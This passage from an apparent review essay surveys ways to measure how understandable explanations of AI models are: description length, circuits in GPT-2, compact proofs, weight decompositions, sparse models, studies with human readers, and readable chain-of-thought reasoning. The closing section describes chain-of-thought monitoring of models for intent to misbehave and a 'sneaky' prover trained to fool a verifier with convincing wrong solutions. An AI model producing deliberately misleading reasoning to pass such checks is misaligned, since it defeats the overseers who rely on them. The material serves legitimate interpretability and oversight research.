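bits. The term log₂ D is the cost of saying which feature is active. To keep the same accuracy with fewer active features, one usually needs a larger dictionary, so each feature costs more bits to name. For an activation of GPT-2, with seven bits per number, the formula gives the last two rows below. The first row is simply 768 × 7 bits, because a sender who transmits every number in a fixed order doesn't have to name any of them:

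| Description | Active features | Dictionary size | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 768 numbers themselves | 768 | 768 | 5,376 |
| A typical sparse autoencoder | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| One entry for every possible text of 128 tokens | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | 2,006 |

The paper gives 13,993 bits for the last row, apparently from multiplying the seven bits by log₂ D instead of adding them. The sparse autoencoder still has the shortest description, but by a smaller margin, and it is the only inexact one of the three.

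The single active feature in the last row only identifies the text that the model has read. Ordinary text is predictable, so a good compression program could probably encode it in fewer than 1,405 bits. The main problem with this dictionary is its size, which the bit count omits because a sender transmits the dictionary only once. Omitting it is reasonable for 25,000 features but absurd for 50,257¹²⁸. A reader would also learn nothing from such a feature about how the model represents the text.

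Ayonrinde and colleagues choose a dictionary by fixing the allowed error and training autoencoders of different widths that all meet it. They round the strengths as coarsely as the error allows, add up the entropy of each feature's strengths, and keep the autoencoder with the fewest bits. On images of handwritten digits, the narrowest dictionaries contained small fragments of digits, the widest contained almost whole digits, and the one with the shortest description contained pen strokes that several digits share. Strokes seem the most natural parts, but this is a judgement by eye, and the study did not test it with readers.

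The same criterion limits "feature splitting", in which a larger dictionary replaces one concept with many narrow ones, such as dozens of features for the letter "P" in different contexts. Suppose two concepts each occur in 10% of activations, independently of each other. Adding a third feature for "both" reduces the average number of active features from 0.20 to 0.19, because one feature replaces two when the concepts occur together. But it lengthens the description from 0.938 to 0.954 bits. If the concepts occur together in 8% of activations, the third feature shortens the description to 0.685 bits. A penalty on active features therefore always favours the split, while counting bits favours it only when the concepts occur together often enough.

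### Circuits

A sparse autoencoder describes a model's state, while a circuit describes how the model computes something. A circuit is the part of a network that researchers hold responsible for one behaviour. The best-studied example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which examines how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The circuit uses 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which move information between tokens. In words, the explanation is short: the circuit finds the names, discards the one that appears twice, and outputs the other.

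To test the circuit, the researchers "knocked out" the heads outside it by replacing their outputs with averages over similar sentences that had three unrelated names. They then measured how much higher the model scored "Mary" than "John". The full model's average margin was 3.56. They used three tests:

- **Faithfulness** requires the circuit alone to perform like the full model. Its margin was about 3.10, or 87% of the model's.
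- **Completeness** requires the circuit and the model to keep matching when the same heads are knocked out of both. They did match for random sets of heads and for whole classes of heads. But a search for bad cases found sets that produced a gap of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's whole margin.
- **Minimality** requires every head in the circuit to matter in some situation. Each one changed the margin by at least 1% of its original value.

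A circuit can score better on faithfulness by leaving things out. A smaller circuit came within 0.1 of the full model's margin, while the 26-head circuit was 0.46 away. The smaller one omits some heads that push against the right answer, which may be why it scores better. It also omits eight backup heads, which take over when the main ones fail. When the researchers knocked out all the heads that normally copy the name, the margin fell by only 5%. An explanation without the backup heads is shorter and looks more faithful, but anyone relying on it would wrongly predict that knocking out the main heads ruins the model's performance.

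The verbal explanation also led to a correct prediction. If the model discards repeated names, repeating Mary's name as well should cause more errors. The model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one on 23% of such sentences, compared with 0.7% of the original ones. Wang and colleagues point out that someone could have found these sentences without the circuit.

The figure of 87% depends on how one tests the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices a researcher must make. For example, one can knock out whole heads or single connections, and replace an output with zero, with an average, or with its value on another sentence. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices. Seemingly minor changes often altered the scores considerably.

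These choices also change what the circuit has to do. An average over sentences with the same grammar still carries information about that grammar, so the circuit only has to pick the right name. The circuit would have to handle the grammar too if zeros were used, because they remove that information. A circuit's faithfulness score is therefore meaningful only together with the test that produced it.

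A circuit's score also depends on the sentences used to test it. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports scores for circuits that an algorithm found in GPT-2, each limited to 5% of the model's connections. One circuit found on sentences about two people scored 0.07 on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences about three people. Even the first score is low, so the algorithm may simply have found a poor circuit.

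### Proofs as a test of understanding

Knocking out heads measures average behaviour on chosen inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) set a stricter test by turning an explanation into a proof that the model reaches at least a certain accuracy. Wherever the explanation leaves something out, the proof must cover the worst case. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), researchers can use this to judge an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together, because better explanations give tighter guarantees and shorter proofs.

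The models were 151 tiny transformers that output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. They give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, then copy the number with the most attention. Most of each proof is a calculation, so a proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations needed to check it.

| What the proof uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
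|---|---|---|
| Nothing: it runs the model on all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| The model's separate paths, which make it enough to check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also the pattern of attention, and which quantities barely vary | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without using which quantities barely vary | 2 million | 34.9% |

Shortening the proof by a factor of about four million lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points, but shortening it by a further factor of 16 lowers the guarantee by another 25 points. Understanding the model better improves the guarantee without lengthening the proof, as the last two rows show. Some proofs replace the attention calculation with its single strongest pattern. Among proofs of the same kind, the guarantee was tighter for models in which that pattern was more dominant, which made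 the simplification more faithful.

The table shows the tradeoff only among the 102 proof strategies that Gross and colleagues tried, so someone may find a proof that is both shorter and tighter. But the researchers identify an obstacle that may be hard to remove. Attention depends on a product of several matrices, and simplifying each matrix leaves a small error. In practice, these errors mostly don't build up, but a proof that doesn't explain why must assume that they combine in the worst possible way. This makes the error bound orders of magnitude too large and the guarantee useless. The researchers suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why the errors stay small.

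If so, a worst-case guarantee could require a long proof even when the model's algorithm is easy to state. The description "It attends to the largest number and copies it" is short, clear and almost always right. As with the lender's rare exception, the conflict is much sharper for worst-case error than for average error. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might settle for guarantees about typical behaviour.

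### Dividing up the weights

Circuits made of attention heads are built from the network's existing components, but a single mechanism may be spread over several heads or layers. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) instead divide the network's weights into new components. They want the components to be faithful, meaning that they add up to the original weights, and minimal, meaning that as few as possible are needed for any one input. They also want each component to be simple, as measured by the rank of its matrices (roughly, how many independent directions it acts on).

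None of these aims involves a reader, although they sound like faithfulness, compactness and comprehensibility. Faithfulness in this sense is also easy to achieve, because even an arbitrary split of the weights gives pieces that add up to the whole. The method recovered the known mechanisms of three kinds of toy model.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to a small but complete language model with 67 million parameters. Its method, VPD, adds a stricter condition. If some components are unnecessary for an input, removing any combination of them, wholly or partly, must leave the output almost unchanged.

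Without this condition, one could invent a separate component for every training input, each built to give the right output on that input alone. A single component would then perfectly explain each output, but the full set of components would be a lookup table that reveals nothing about the network.

VPD found about 10,000 active components, of which an average of 205 matter at each token. With all of them switched on, the prediction loss was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original model. With only those that matter at each token, it was between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff. The original model had reached that level after 8–12% of its training, so the short description loses much of what the model learned.

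The components also fail the stricter condition. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for harmful combinations of supposedly unnecessary components. The KL divergence between the altered and original outputs was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320. They argue against requiring full robustness, because a long enough search can exploit tiny random effects that never matter in practice. A description that ignores those effects is slightly unfaithful but much shorter. How much robustness is enough remains an open question.

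The researchers also compared VPD with transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but approximate what a layer computes. VPD predicted text better for a given number of active parts when each method used its standard training objective, but this advantage disappeared when the objectives were the same. The methods differed more clearly in feature splitting. When the researchers increased VPD's capacity eightfold, it kept using 6,500 to 7,000 components, while the number of features in the transcoders grew almost in proportion to their capacity. Splitting therefore seems to result from how researchers train these tools rather than being necessary for a more accurate description.

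In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) have since applied the method to weights of Qwen-3-8B, a model with over 100 times as many parameters. The same weights can be decomposed in many ways, so the paper restricts the choice by tying each component to the activation features it reads or writes.

A more basic problem is that VPD is designed to find a short description of the weights in use, but a reader wants one of the computation. Bushnaq and colleagues call the first a proxy for the second, and say nobody has a good general measure of how simple a component's computation is.

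### Scoring the parts automatically

Researchers usually have language models label and score components because there are thousands of them. Bushnaq and colleagues used a test called intruder detection, in which a language model sees several inputs that activate a component and one that doesn't, and has to pick the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. VPD's components scored about as well as the features of ordinary transcoders, after the researchers filtered out inputs on which a component had very little importance.

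This test shows whether the inputs have something in common that a language model can recognise. It doesn't check whether anyone has described it correctly, or whether the description would help a person predict the model's behaviour. Labels can be wrong even when the pattern is simple. For example, two components tend to activate just after the first token of a text, but the automatic labelling seems to have missed this, perhaps because position is less obvious than meaning.

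Ayonrinde and colleagues hope that description length can measure interpretability less subjectively and reduce the need for human ratings. This would work only if shorter descriptions were reliably easier to understand.

### When does compression help the reader?

Gauderis and colleagues set out conditions under which it does, using two quantities from their theory: the representation cost, L_rep, of describing the parts and their wiring, and the interpretation cost, L_int, of matching the parts to the reader's concepts. They prove that the length of the explanation in bits is at most the sum of the two.

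Suppose we rewrite a model M as M′, which behaves the same but has a lower representation cost. By their "parsimony criterion", the rewrite reduces the total if and only if

L_rep(M) − L_rep(M′) ≥ L_int(M′) − L_int(M)

In other words, the bits saved on the parts must at least cover any extra bits needed to make sense of them. (With equality, the total stays the same.)

One example is a small linear model that names an animal and its colour from 64 inputs. Its description length is 8 bits for each weight plus 16 for each box or wire in a diagram of the model. As one large box, the model takes 2,096 bits. Dividing it into three connected boxes reduces this to 1,824 bits, but the part that decides the colour still receives some unnecessary information about the animal. Removing the wire that carries this information reduces the total to 1,744 bits and separates the two decisions, so the shorter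 description is also clearer.

The animal decision passes through two boxes. Because the model is linear, we can merge them into one, which reduces the total further to 1,136 bits but removes the four intermediate numbers that the first box computes. If those numbers stood for something familiar, such as fur or feathers, the reader would lose a useful step, and the merged version would be less faithful to the mechanism. We can't tell from the number of bits alone whether this matters.

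Two assumptions would make compression a safer guide:

- The code for measuring representation cost could be "comonotonic", which means that a shorter representation is never harder to match to human concepts. Every compression then meets the parsimony criterion.
- The model's function could be "compositionally sparse", which means that it breaks down into a manageable number of simple functions, each with only a few inputs. This keeps the diagram from becoming enormous.

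The first assumption comes close to assuming the conclusion. Gauderis and colleagues support it with a conjecture called the weak principle of explanatory optimism, which holds that people can understand most of the important behaviour of an intelligent system. They suggest choosing a code that gives shorter descriptions to structures people tend to find clear, such as sparse or hierarchical ones.

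An ordinary count of conditions would not be such a code. For example, the nested rule for the nine-feature vote was much shorter than the list but probably no easier to recognise as a vote. The criterion defines what to compare, but nobody has measured how much effort real readers need to interpret an explanation, so researchers can't yet use it to choose between two explanations.

### Models trained to be easier to explain

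Another approach is to train models whose parts are easier to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could without exceeding a fixed error. The remaining circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as those from an ordinary model with the same overall prediction loss.

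The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another detects whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string. This account is short and easy to follow, and it is faithful in the sense that the circuit does the task almost perfectly on its own. Removing the circuits and keeping the rest of the model severely damages performance.

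Another circuit determines whether to close a nested list with one bracket or two. It estimates the depth of nesting by averaging a signal from the open brackets over all the text so far. The researchers realised that a very long list would dilute this average, and the model did close long nested lists with too few brackets. Long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability. Understanding the circuit let the researchers predict a new error, which is better evidence of comprehensibility than a count of connections.

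With the total number of weights fixed, forcing more of them to be zero made the circuits smaller but the model worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights predicted text better and also had smaller circuits. But the larger model is more complex by another measure of compactness, because stating which of its weights are nonzero takes more bits.

The larger drawback is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the best models. It also remains difficult to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

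Small circuits don't explain the whole model either. The researchers fully examined only three circuits, which they chose for their apparent simplicity, and each took about a day. The quotation-mark circuit uses 9 of the 41 connections between its four main components and the rest of the network. The bracket circuit's main channels have 283 such connections, and components that the simplified account leaves out add another 1,217. What these parts do in other tasks is mostly unexplained.

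A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), works from single weights instead of tasks. Only the nonzero weights in a sparse model need explaining, and the paper found that a substantial fraction of them can be explained one at a time, far more than in an ordinary model.

Like RECAP, sparse training changes the model, so it can't show how best to explain an existing one. Gao and colleagues therefore also trained sparse models alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. In the sparse model, they changed the signal for a double quotation mark to that for a single one, then translated the change into the ordinary model. This made the ordinary model much more likely to close a quoted string with a single mark. A similar edit for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These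 are early results from four-layer models, but they suggest that a sparse model could serve as a readable explanation of an ordinary one.

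## What do experiments with human readers show?

The researchers who trained weight-sparse models understood one circuit well enough to predict an error, but they had built the model themselves. Controlled experiments test whether other people can use an explanation. Most experiments so far have used small models, such as price formulas and image classifiers, and explanation methods from the 2010s.

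### Truth and coverage

In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) separately varied an explanation's soundness (how true each statement in it is) and its completeness (how much of the system it covers). More complete explanations are usually longer, so the study is also relevant to compactness.

Seventeen people without a computer science background listened to songs a program had picked for them, read explanations on paper, and told a researcher why they thought the program had chosen each song. The program used similar listeners to find artists, then chose songs by a vote of 100 decision trees. The soundest explanation described those trees. A less sound one replaced them with a single tree that approximated the vote, and the least sound used a tree that contained only one question. The most complete explanations showed all 15 similar listeners and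 a flow chart of the whole process, while the least complete showed only five listeners and no flow chart.

The researchers scored each person's understanding from 0 to 10, based on correct minus incorrect statements. They had expected a moderately sound and complete explanation to strike the best balance, but most people who read it scored near the bottom. Three of the four highest scores went to people who read the soundest and most complete version. People who read sound but incomplete explanations had some of the worst scores. Those who read complete but unsound ones had the second-highest average score, but also gave the three lowest ratings of trust.

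Each version had only four or five readers, so these differences could easily be due to chance. The score also favoured the complete versions, because the flow chart described the process that the researchers asked about. But the study is evidence against the idea that people always understand a simplified explanation better.

### What slows readers down

Later studies used many more people and varied the form of the explanation more precisely. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, recruited 600 people online. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, recruited another 900. After the researchers excluded people who failed practice questions or took far too long on a question, 452 remained in the first study and 367 in the second.

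The participants read sets of rules about imaginary aliens, such as which foods an alien likes when it is windy or which medicines suit its symptoms. In the earlier study, they judged whether a recommended meal or medicine fitted the rules. In the later study, they also made recommendations themselves and said whether changing one fact would change the answer. The table gives the estimated change in the time people took to answer correctly.

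| Change to the rules | Narayanan and colleagues: recipes / medicines | Lage and colleagues: recipes / medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +3.8 / +3.3 seconds | +1.0 / +1.2 seconds |
| One more item in each line's conclusion | +1.3 / +1.7 | +1.6 / +2.4 |
| One more new concept | +8.4 / +4.6 | +5.9 / +6.0 |
| Writing concepts out in the rules instead of defining them by name | −15.3 / −11.8 | −7.9 / −13.0 |
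| One more repetition of the input conditions | +2.4 / +2.1 | +0.9 / +1.9 |

The later study confirmed that new concepts slow readers down. Going from one new concept to five added about 26 seconds in the earlier study and 24 in the later one. Going from two lines to ten added about 28 seconds in the earlier study but only 9 in the later one, perhaps because the later study included other kinds of question. Repetition had no statistically significant effect on time in the later study.

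Longer rules mostly slow readers down without making them less accurate. Lage and colleagues found no significant effect of any of these changes on accuracy. In the medical version of the earlier study by Narayanan and colleagues, accuracy fell slightly as the number of lines grew but rose with the number of new concepts. They suggest that some kinds of difficulty may make people concentrate.

These experiments isolate comprehensibility well, because the rules were always exactly true of the imaginary system. But a longer set of rules usually described a more complicated system, so most of the table doesn't show the effect of explaining the same system at greater length.

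The comparison between named and written-out concepts comes closer, because it changes the form of the rules but not their logic. People took 8 to 15 seconds longer when the rules defined a concept by name. This seems to count against shortening an explanation by defining a term for a condition such as "at least five of nine". However, each question was about a different alien with different rules, so participants could not reuse a definition they had learned.

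### Is a shorter explanation easier?

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants saw either its formula or only its output. On the ten ordinary test apartments, the two models gave identical predictions after rounding, so differences between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

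In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. The reported test statistics imply an advantage of about 0.9 standard deviations over the other three groups, which is a large effect. People who saw the eight-feature formula were the worst, by about 0.6 standard deviations, and did worse even than people who saw no formula. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, replicated both results.

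In this experiment, the short and long formulas each described their own model exactly, so they were equally faithful, but the longer one was harder to understand. The two formulas give different results for some apartments, so someone who wanted to know how the eight-feature model treats a high maintenance fee would need the longer one.

People also tend to give short explanations higher ratings for comfort. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, a 2025 study, people rated the raw reasoning text of the language model R1 as less interpretable than summaries of it. They rated step-by-step traces generated by an algorithm highest, so structure may have mattered as well as length.

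Such ratings can mislead. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* compared summaries with detailed explanations of a model's training data. Participants found the summaries more comfortable, but the paper warns that ease of use doesn't make an explanation adequate. Showing all the details at once didn't consistently improve people's critiques over the summaries. When readers could open the details step by step, they took in much more material and reported about the same mental effort as readers of the summaries. The way a long explanation is presented can therefore reduce the effort of reading it.

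Shortening an explanation doesn't always help. *Less or More* (2025) tested explanations of a language model's recommendations on very small screens. Participants understood the recommendations better with any explanation than with none, but restructuring the text for a quick glance made no significant difference. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) describes an experiment in which 70 healthcare professionals tried to improve a classifier by editing its training data. Those who saw explanations of both the data and the model achieved higher accuracy than those who saw only one kind.

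People don't agree on what a simple explanation is for, which is part of the difficulty. In *Simplicity is not as simple as you think* (2025), Sinha, Mickus and colleagues tested entropy as a measure of compactness. Entropy is low when an explanation puts most of its weight on a few words. Three annotators looked at pairs of explanations for how a model had classified a film review. For each pair, they chose which explanation was simpler, which emphasised the words they would have noticed themselves, and which was easier to make sense of.

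The annotators largely agreed on which explanation was simpler, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.92 between them, but agreed much less on which was easier to make sense of (0.23 to 0.32). Low entropy was a fair guide to which explanation they found simpler, with a correlation of 0.63, but a poor guide to which they found easier to make sense of, with a correlation of only 0.22.

Sinha and colleagues also found that on four datasets the best classifiers had less simple explanations than the worst, by 0.3 to 0.7 standard deviations. Choosing models by the simplicity of their explanations might therefore lead to worse models. The study had three annotators and did not test whether they could use the explanations, so it is better evidence against relying on entropy than for any alternative.

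### Can readers predict the model?

Simulatability experiments test whether explanations help people predict a model's outputs, and the results are often disappointing. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) had 32 students make these predictions before and after seeing explanations. To rule out easy ways of scoring well, they never explained the exact inputs used in the test, and they made sure the model was wrong on half of those inputs, so knowing the right answer didn't help.

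One model judged whether film reviews were positive, and the other whether people earned over $50,000 a year. The researchers compared five explanation methods, grouping the responses by dataset and then by type of test. Only two of these 20 overlapping comparisons showed a significant improvement:

- LIME improved predictions on the income data by 11.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 2.4 to 20.1.
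- Showing the most similar stored example improved predictions about edited inputs by 9.5 points, with an interval of 1.0 to 18.1.

At this threshold, about one comparison in 20 would look significant by chance. The intervals for the other 18 are also wide enough to include useful effects. A combination of four explanations raised accuracy by only 3.8 points on reviews and 0.3 on income, although participants rated it among the best. For reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 out of 7 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. The study found no evidence that people can tell which explanations help them.

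A much larger study found bigger gains for some tasks. Colin, Fel and colleagues (*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, 2021) recruited 1,150 people to learn how image classifiers behave. Each person saw 15 images with the classifier's outputs over three sessions, and predicted its outputs on new images after each session. Most also saw maps of the pixels that had mattered to those outputs, but only while learning.

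One classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow. In the last session, people who had trained with visual maps from a method called Grad-CAM correctly predicted 84.1% of the classifier's outputs, compared with 62.9% for people who had seen no maps. On a task about leaves, the best maps raised average accuracy by about 13% relative to no maps. On a task with two similar species of fox, no method helped significantly. The fox result agrees with earlier work, including a study described in *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), in which visual maps didn't help people predict the outputs of a model that answers questions about pictures.

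Colin and colleagues believe there is a tradeoff between how much information an explanation provides and how well people understand it. Their data support this only weakly. They measured complexity by the size of the compressed map, and simpler maps were clearly more useful only for the husky task. A standard test of faithfulness removes the pixels a map marks as most important and records the fall in the classifier's score. Results on this test also predicted usefulness poorly, and if anything, the more faithful maps were less useful.

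The researchers instead attribute the failure on foxes to the maps showing which parts of an image the classifier relies on, but not which features it uses there. If the ears are highlighted for both species, the reader still doesn't know which ear shape indicates which species. A more informative explanation might therefore have been more useful without being harder to understand.

A language model can also explain its own answers in words, although earlier studies suggest that these explanations may not reflect how it reached those answers. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed people yes-or-no questions with GPT-4's answers and asked them to predict its answers to altered versions. For example, "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" might become a question about a sports car. People predicted more accurately when they also saw GPT-4's explanation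 of its original answer. The size of such gains depended strongly on how the researchers altered the questions, so a measured benefit may partly reflect the choice of test.

### Do clear explanations help people catch errors?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether seeing a model's formula helps people correct its mistakes. They showed participants an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and didn't use the number of bedrooms, so its price was much too high. Participants who could see the formula corrected the price less than those who couldn't.

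| Experiment | Did seeing the formula reduce correction of the error? | Approximate size, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1. New York prices | yes | 0.2 |
| 2. Lower prices | yes | 0.3 |
| 3. People estimated every price before they saw the model | no significant effect | – |
| 4. No warning | yes | 0.4 |
| 4. Warning that the apartment was unusual | no significant effect | – |

(The sizes are calculated from the reported test statistics.) The researchers suspect that the formula overwhelmed people, who then overlooked the strange combination of rooms. In the first two experiments, participants guessed the model's prediction just before giving their own estimate, which may also have pulled that estimate towards it. The effect persisted in the fourth experiment, which dropped the guessing step, so information overload is the more likely cause. A one-line warning removed the disadvantage.

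Other work also finds that explanations can increase overreliance. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues with over 1,500 participants, in which explanations made people more likely to accept a model's recommendations even when the recommendations were wrong. The same review cites a survey that found user studies often give inconsistent results on trust, understanding and performance.

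In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people made a choice, saw an AI's suggestion with an explanation, and could then change their answer. Texts and bar charts held their attention longer and changed more minds than highlighting did, but no type of explanation seemed to help people much in making the right decision. Participants spent much less time on an explanation when the AI agreed with them, which makes errors that the person and the AI share especially hard to catch, however clear the explanation is.

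Understanding a model can also help people find its errors. The husky classifier was wrong on half of the images in the experiment, so people who learned to predict its outputs had learned when it would fail. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used their model's formula to design the apartments it would misprice. They could see at once from the formula that the model overvalued bathrooms, which would have been harder to discover otherwise.

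In these successes, readers were looking for a general flaw in a model, while in most of the failures they judged cases one at a time and had little reason to be suspicious. Clear explanations seem more useful for auditing a model than for supervising its individual decisions, but none of these studies compared the two tasks directly with the same model and readers.

### Teaching readers new concepts

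The experiments above mostly treat the reader's knowledge as fixed. If people can learn a model's concepts, later explanations can use those concepts and be shorter without losing faithfulness. The extra effort a new concept required in the alien experiments might then be worthwhile, because readers would only have to learn the concept once.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and surpassed every human player. Some of these concepts seemed to go beyond existing chess knowledge. The researchers showed four top grandmasters example positions illustrating them, and all four became better at solving such positions.

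This result shows that an unfamiliar machine concept isn't necessarily beyond human understanding. But the participants were four of the best chess players in the world, who already had a rich vocabulary for the game, and the study measured which moves they chose. A player can learn to find the right move without being able to state the concept or predict what AlphaZero would do in other positions.

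Ordinary readers can learn simpler things about a model. In a pilot for the apartment study, people who had seen the two-feature formula gave estimates closer to the model's even before they saw its prediction for a new apartment. They had apparently learned how much the model adds for each bathroom and each square foot. In the leaf experiment, people with no training in botany became better at predicting the classifier from the maps, and could still do so without the maps.

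Some gains from teaching are small. Kenny and colleagues describe an experiment in which people learned to predict blood alcohol levels from examples. On a later test, people who had seen what would have changed each result answered 63.6% of questions correctly, compared with 61.4% for those who had seen causal explanations and 59.0% for a control group. None of these studies measured how much shorter an explanation could become once its reader had learned a concept, so they do not show how much teaching changes the tradeoff.

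### Can a language model replace the reader?

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use language models in place of human readers. *XAI-Arena* (2026) cites moderate to strong correlations between human and language model judgements on tasks such as evaluating summaries, but notes that this research has not focused on the quality of explanations of AI models.

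In the study by Hong and Roth, explanations improved the predictions of both people and language models. Averaged over several models and types of question, explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker language-model judge by about 30 percentage points and of a stronger one by about 15. The stronger judge had less to gain because it already predicted fairly well without explanations.

These gains aren't directly comparable with people's, because only the judges could decline to guess. An explanation could therefore raise the judges' scores just by getting them to answer more often.

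A language model may also ignore the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers that were wrong on half of the test inputs. A reader who always gave the correct label would score 50%. On several datasets, language models scored over 70% without seeing any explanations or examples of the classifier's outputs. They must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors, presumably because the same texts were hard for both.

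Adding explanations changed the scores only slightly, even when the explanations differed greatly in quality. One explanation listed teeth and dental qualifications as signs of the class "dentist", while another listed only professors and scholarship, as signs against it. The average score for the group of classes that included "dentist" was 71.2% with either explanation.

Researchers sometimes replace class names with labels such as "Class 0" to stop language models from solving the task directly. Poché and colleagues showed that this creates a different shortcut. An "explanation" that only revealed which name belonged to which label outscored every real method they tested, although it contained no information about how the classifier works. They recommend including this fake explanation as a baseline and testing more often on the classifier's errors.

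The choice of language model as the reader can reverse the result. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers trained models to explain their own behaviour better. The new explanations helped weak language models predict that behaviour but misled strong ones, because they were specific, confident and often wrong. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* uses a stand-in reader with the same architecture as the model it explains, so some explanations may be easier for the stand-in to use than for a person.

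Stand-ins may be more reliable for ranking explanations than for measuring how useful they are. Kenny and colleagues point out that a language model can get every score wrong and still put two explanations in the right order. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be people's average scores with each explanation, and let ε₁ and ε₂ be the language model's errors in estimating them. The order is certain to survive if

|ε₁ − ε₂| < |μ₁ − μ₂|

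In the blood alcohol experiment, the best explanation beat the control by 4.6 points. A language model that overestimated one of these scores by 10 points and the other by 12 would still rank them correctly. But many effects measured in human experiments in this field are only a few points, so small differences between the model's errors could reverse the ranking.

The researchers tested 14 language models on versions of five human studies. One of the best results came from a study of film recommendations, where GPT-5's average ratings of six kinds of explanation correlated at 0.90 with people's. In the experiment on improving a classifier, 12 of the 14 models produced rankings that correlated positively with the human one, but only five did so clearly. That experiment had three conditions, so a random ranking would have had a one-half chance of correlating positively. Kenny and colleagues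 recommend using language models to supplement tests with people, for instance by choosing which explanations to test, but not to replace them.

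## What does readable reasoning cost a language model?

Most leading language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If we treat this text as an explanation of the answer, we can ask whether it is readable, short and faithful to the computation that produced the answer. A weak language model can stand in for a human reader in training as well as in tests, and researchers have used one to teach a stronger model to write reasoning that people can check.

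Unlike the explanations discussed so far, a chain of thought can be part of the computation it describes. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so on a hard problem it may need to write down intermediate results and use them later. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that this lets overseers look in the chain of thought for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They warn that this opportunity may be fragile and depends on how developers train their models.

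Keeping a model's reasoning text readable may make the model less accurate. It may also make the text unfaithful, meaning that it no longer reflects how the model reached its answer. Most studies measure only one of these effects.

### Training a solver and a checker together

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, made an early measurement of the cost in capability. They trained models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on grade-school maths problems with known answers. A strong model, the prover, wrote solutions. A verifier with about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute scored how likely each solution was to be correct. Training alternated between two steps:

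1. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using a mixture written by provers from earlier rounds.
2. The prover learned to write solutions that the verifier scored highly. A prompt told it to be either "helpful", which earned a reward for convincing correct solutions, or "sneaky", which earned a reward for convincing incorrect ones.

To reject the sneaky solutions, the verifier had to detect real mistakes. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so the father is 45. A sneaky solution from the first round contained the error 5 × 9 = 36. One from the third round used correct arithmetic but made Shawna five times as old as Aliya, which gave 75.

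For comparison, the researchers trained another prover only to get the right answer. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways. Later in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible.

To measure readability, the researchers gave 75 contractors up to 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. They excluded four people who did no better than chance, which left almost 16,000 judgements. According to OpenAI's summary, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from the prover trained heavily for correctness as on less optimised ones. Their accuracy fell most on problems the model couldn't reliably solve, where checking matters most.

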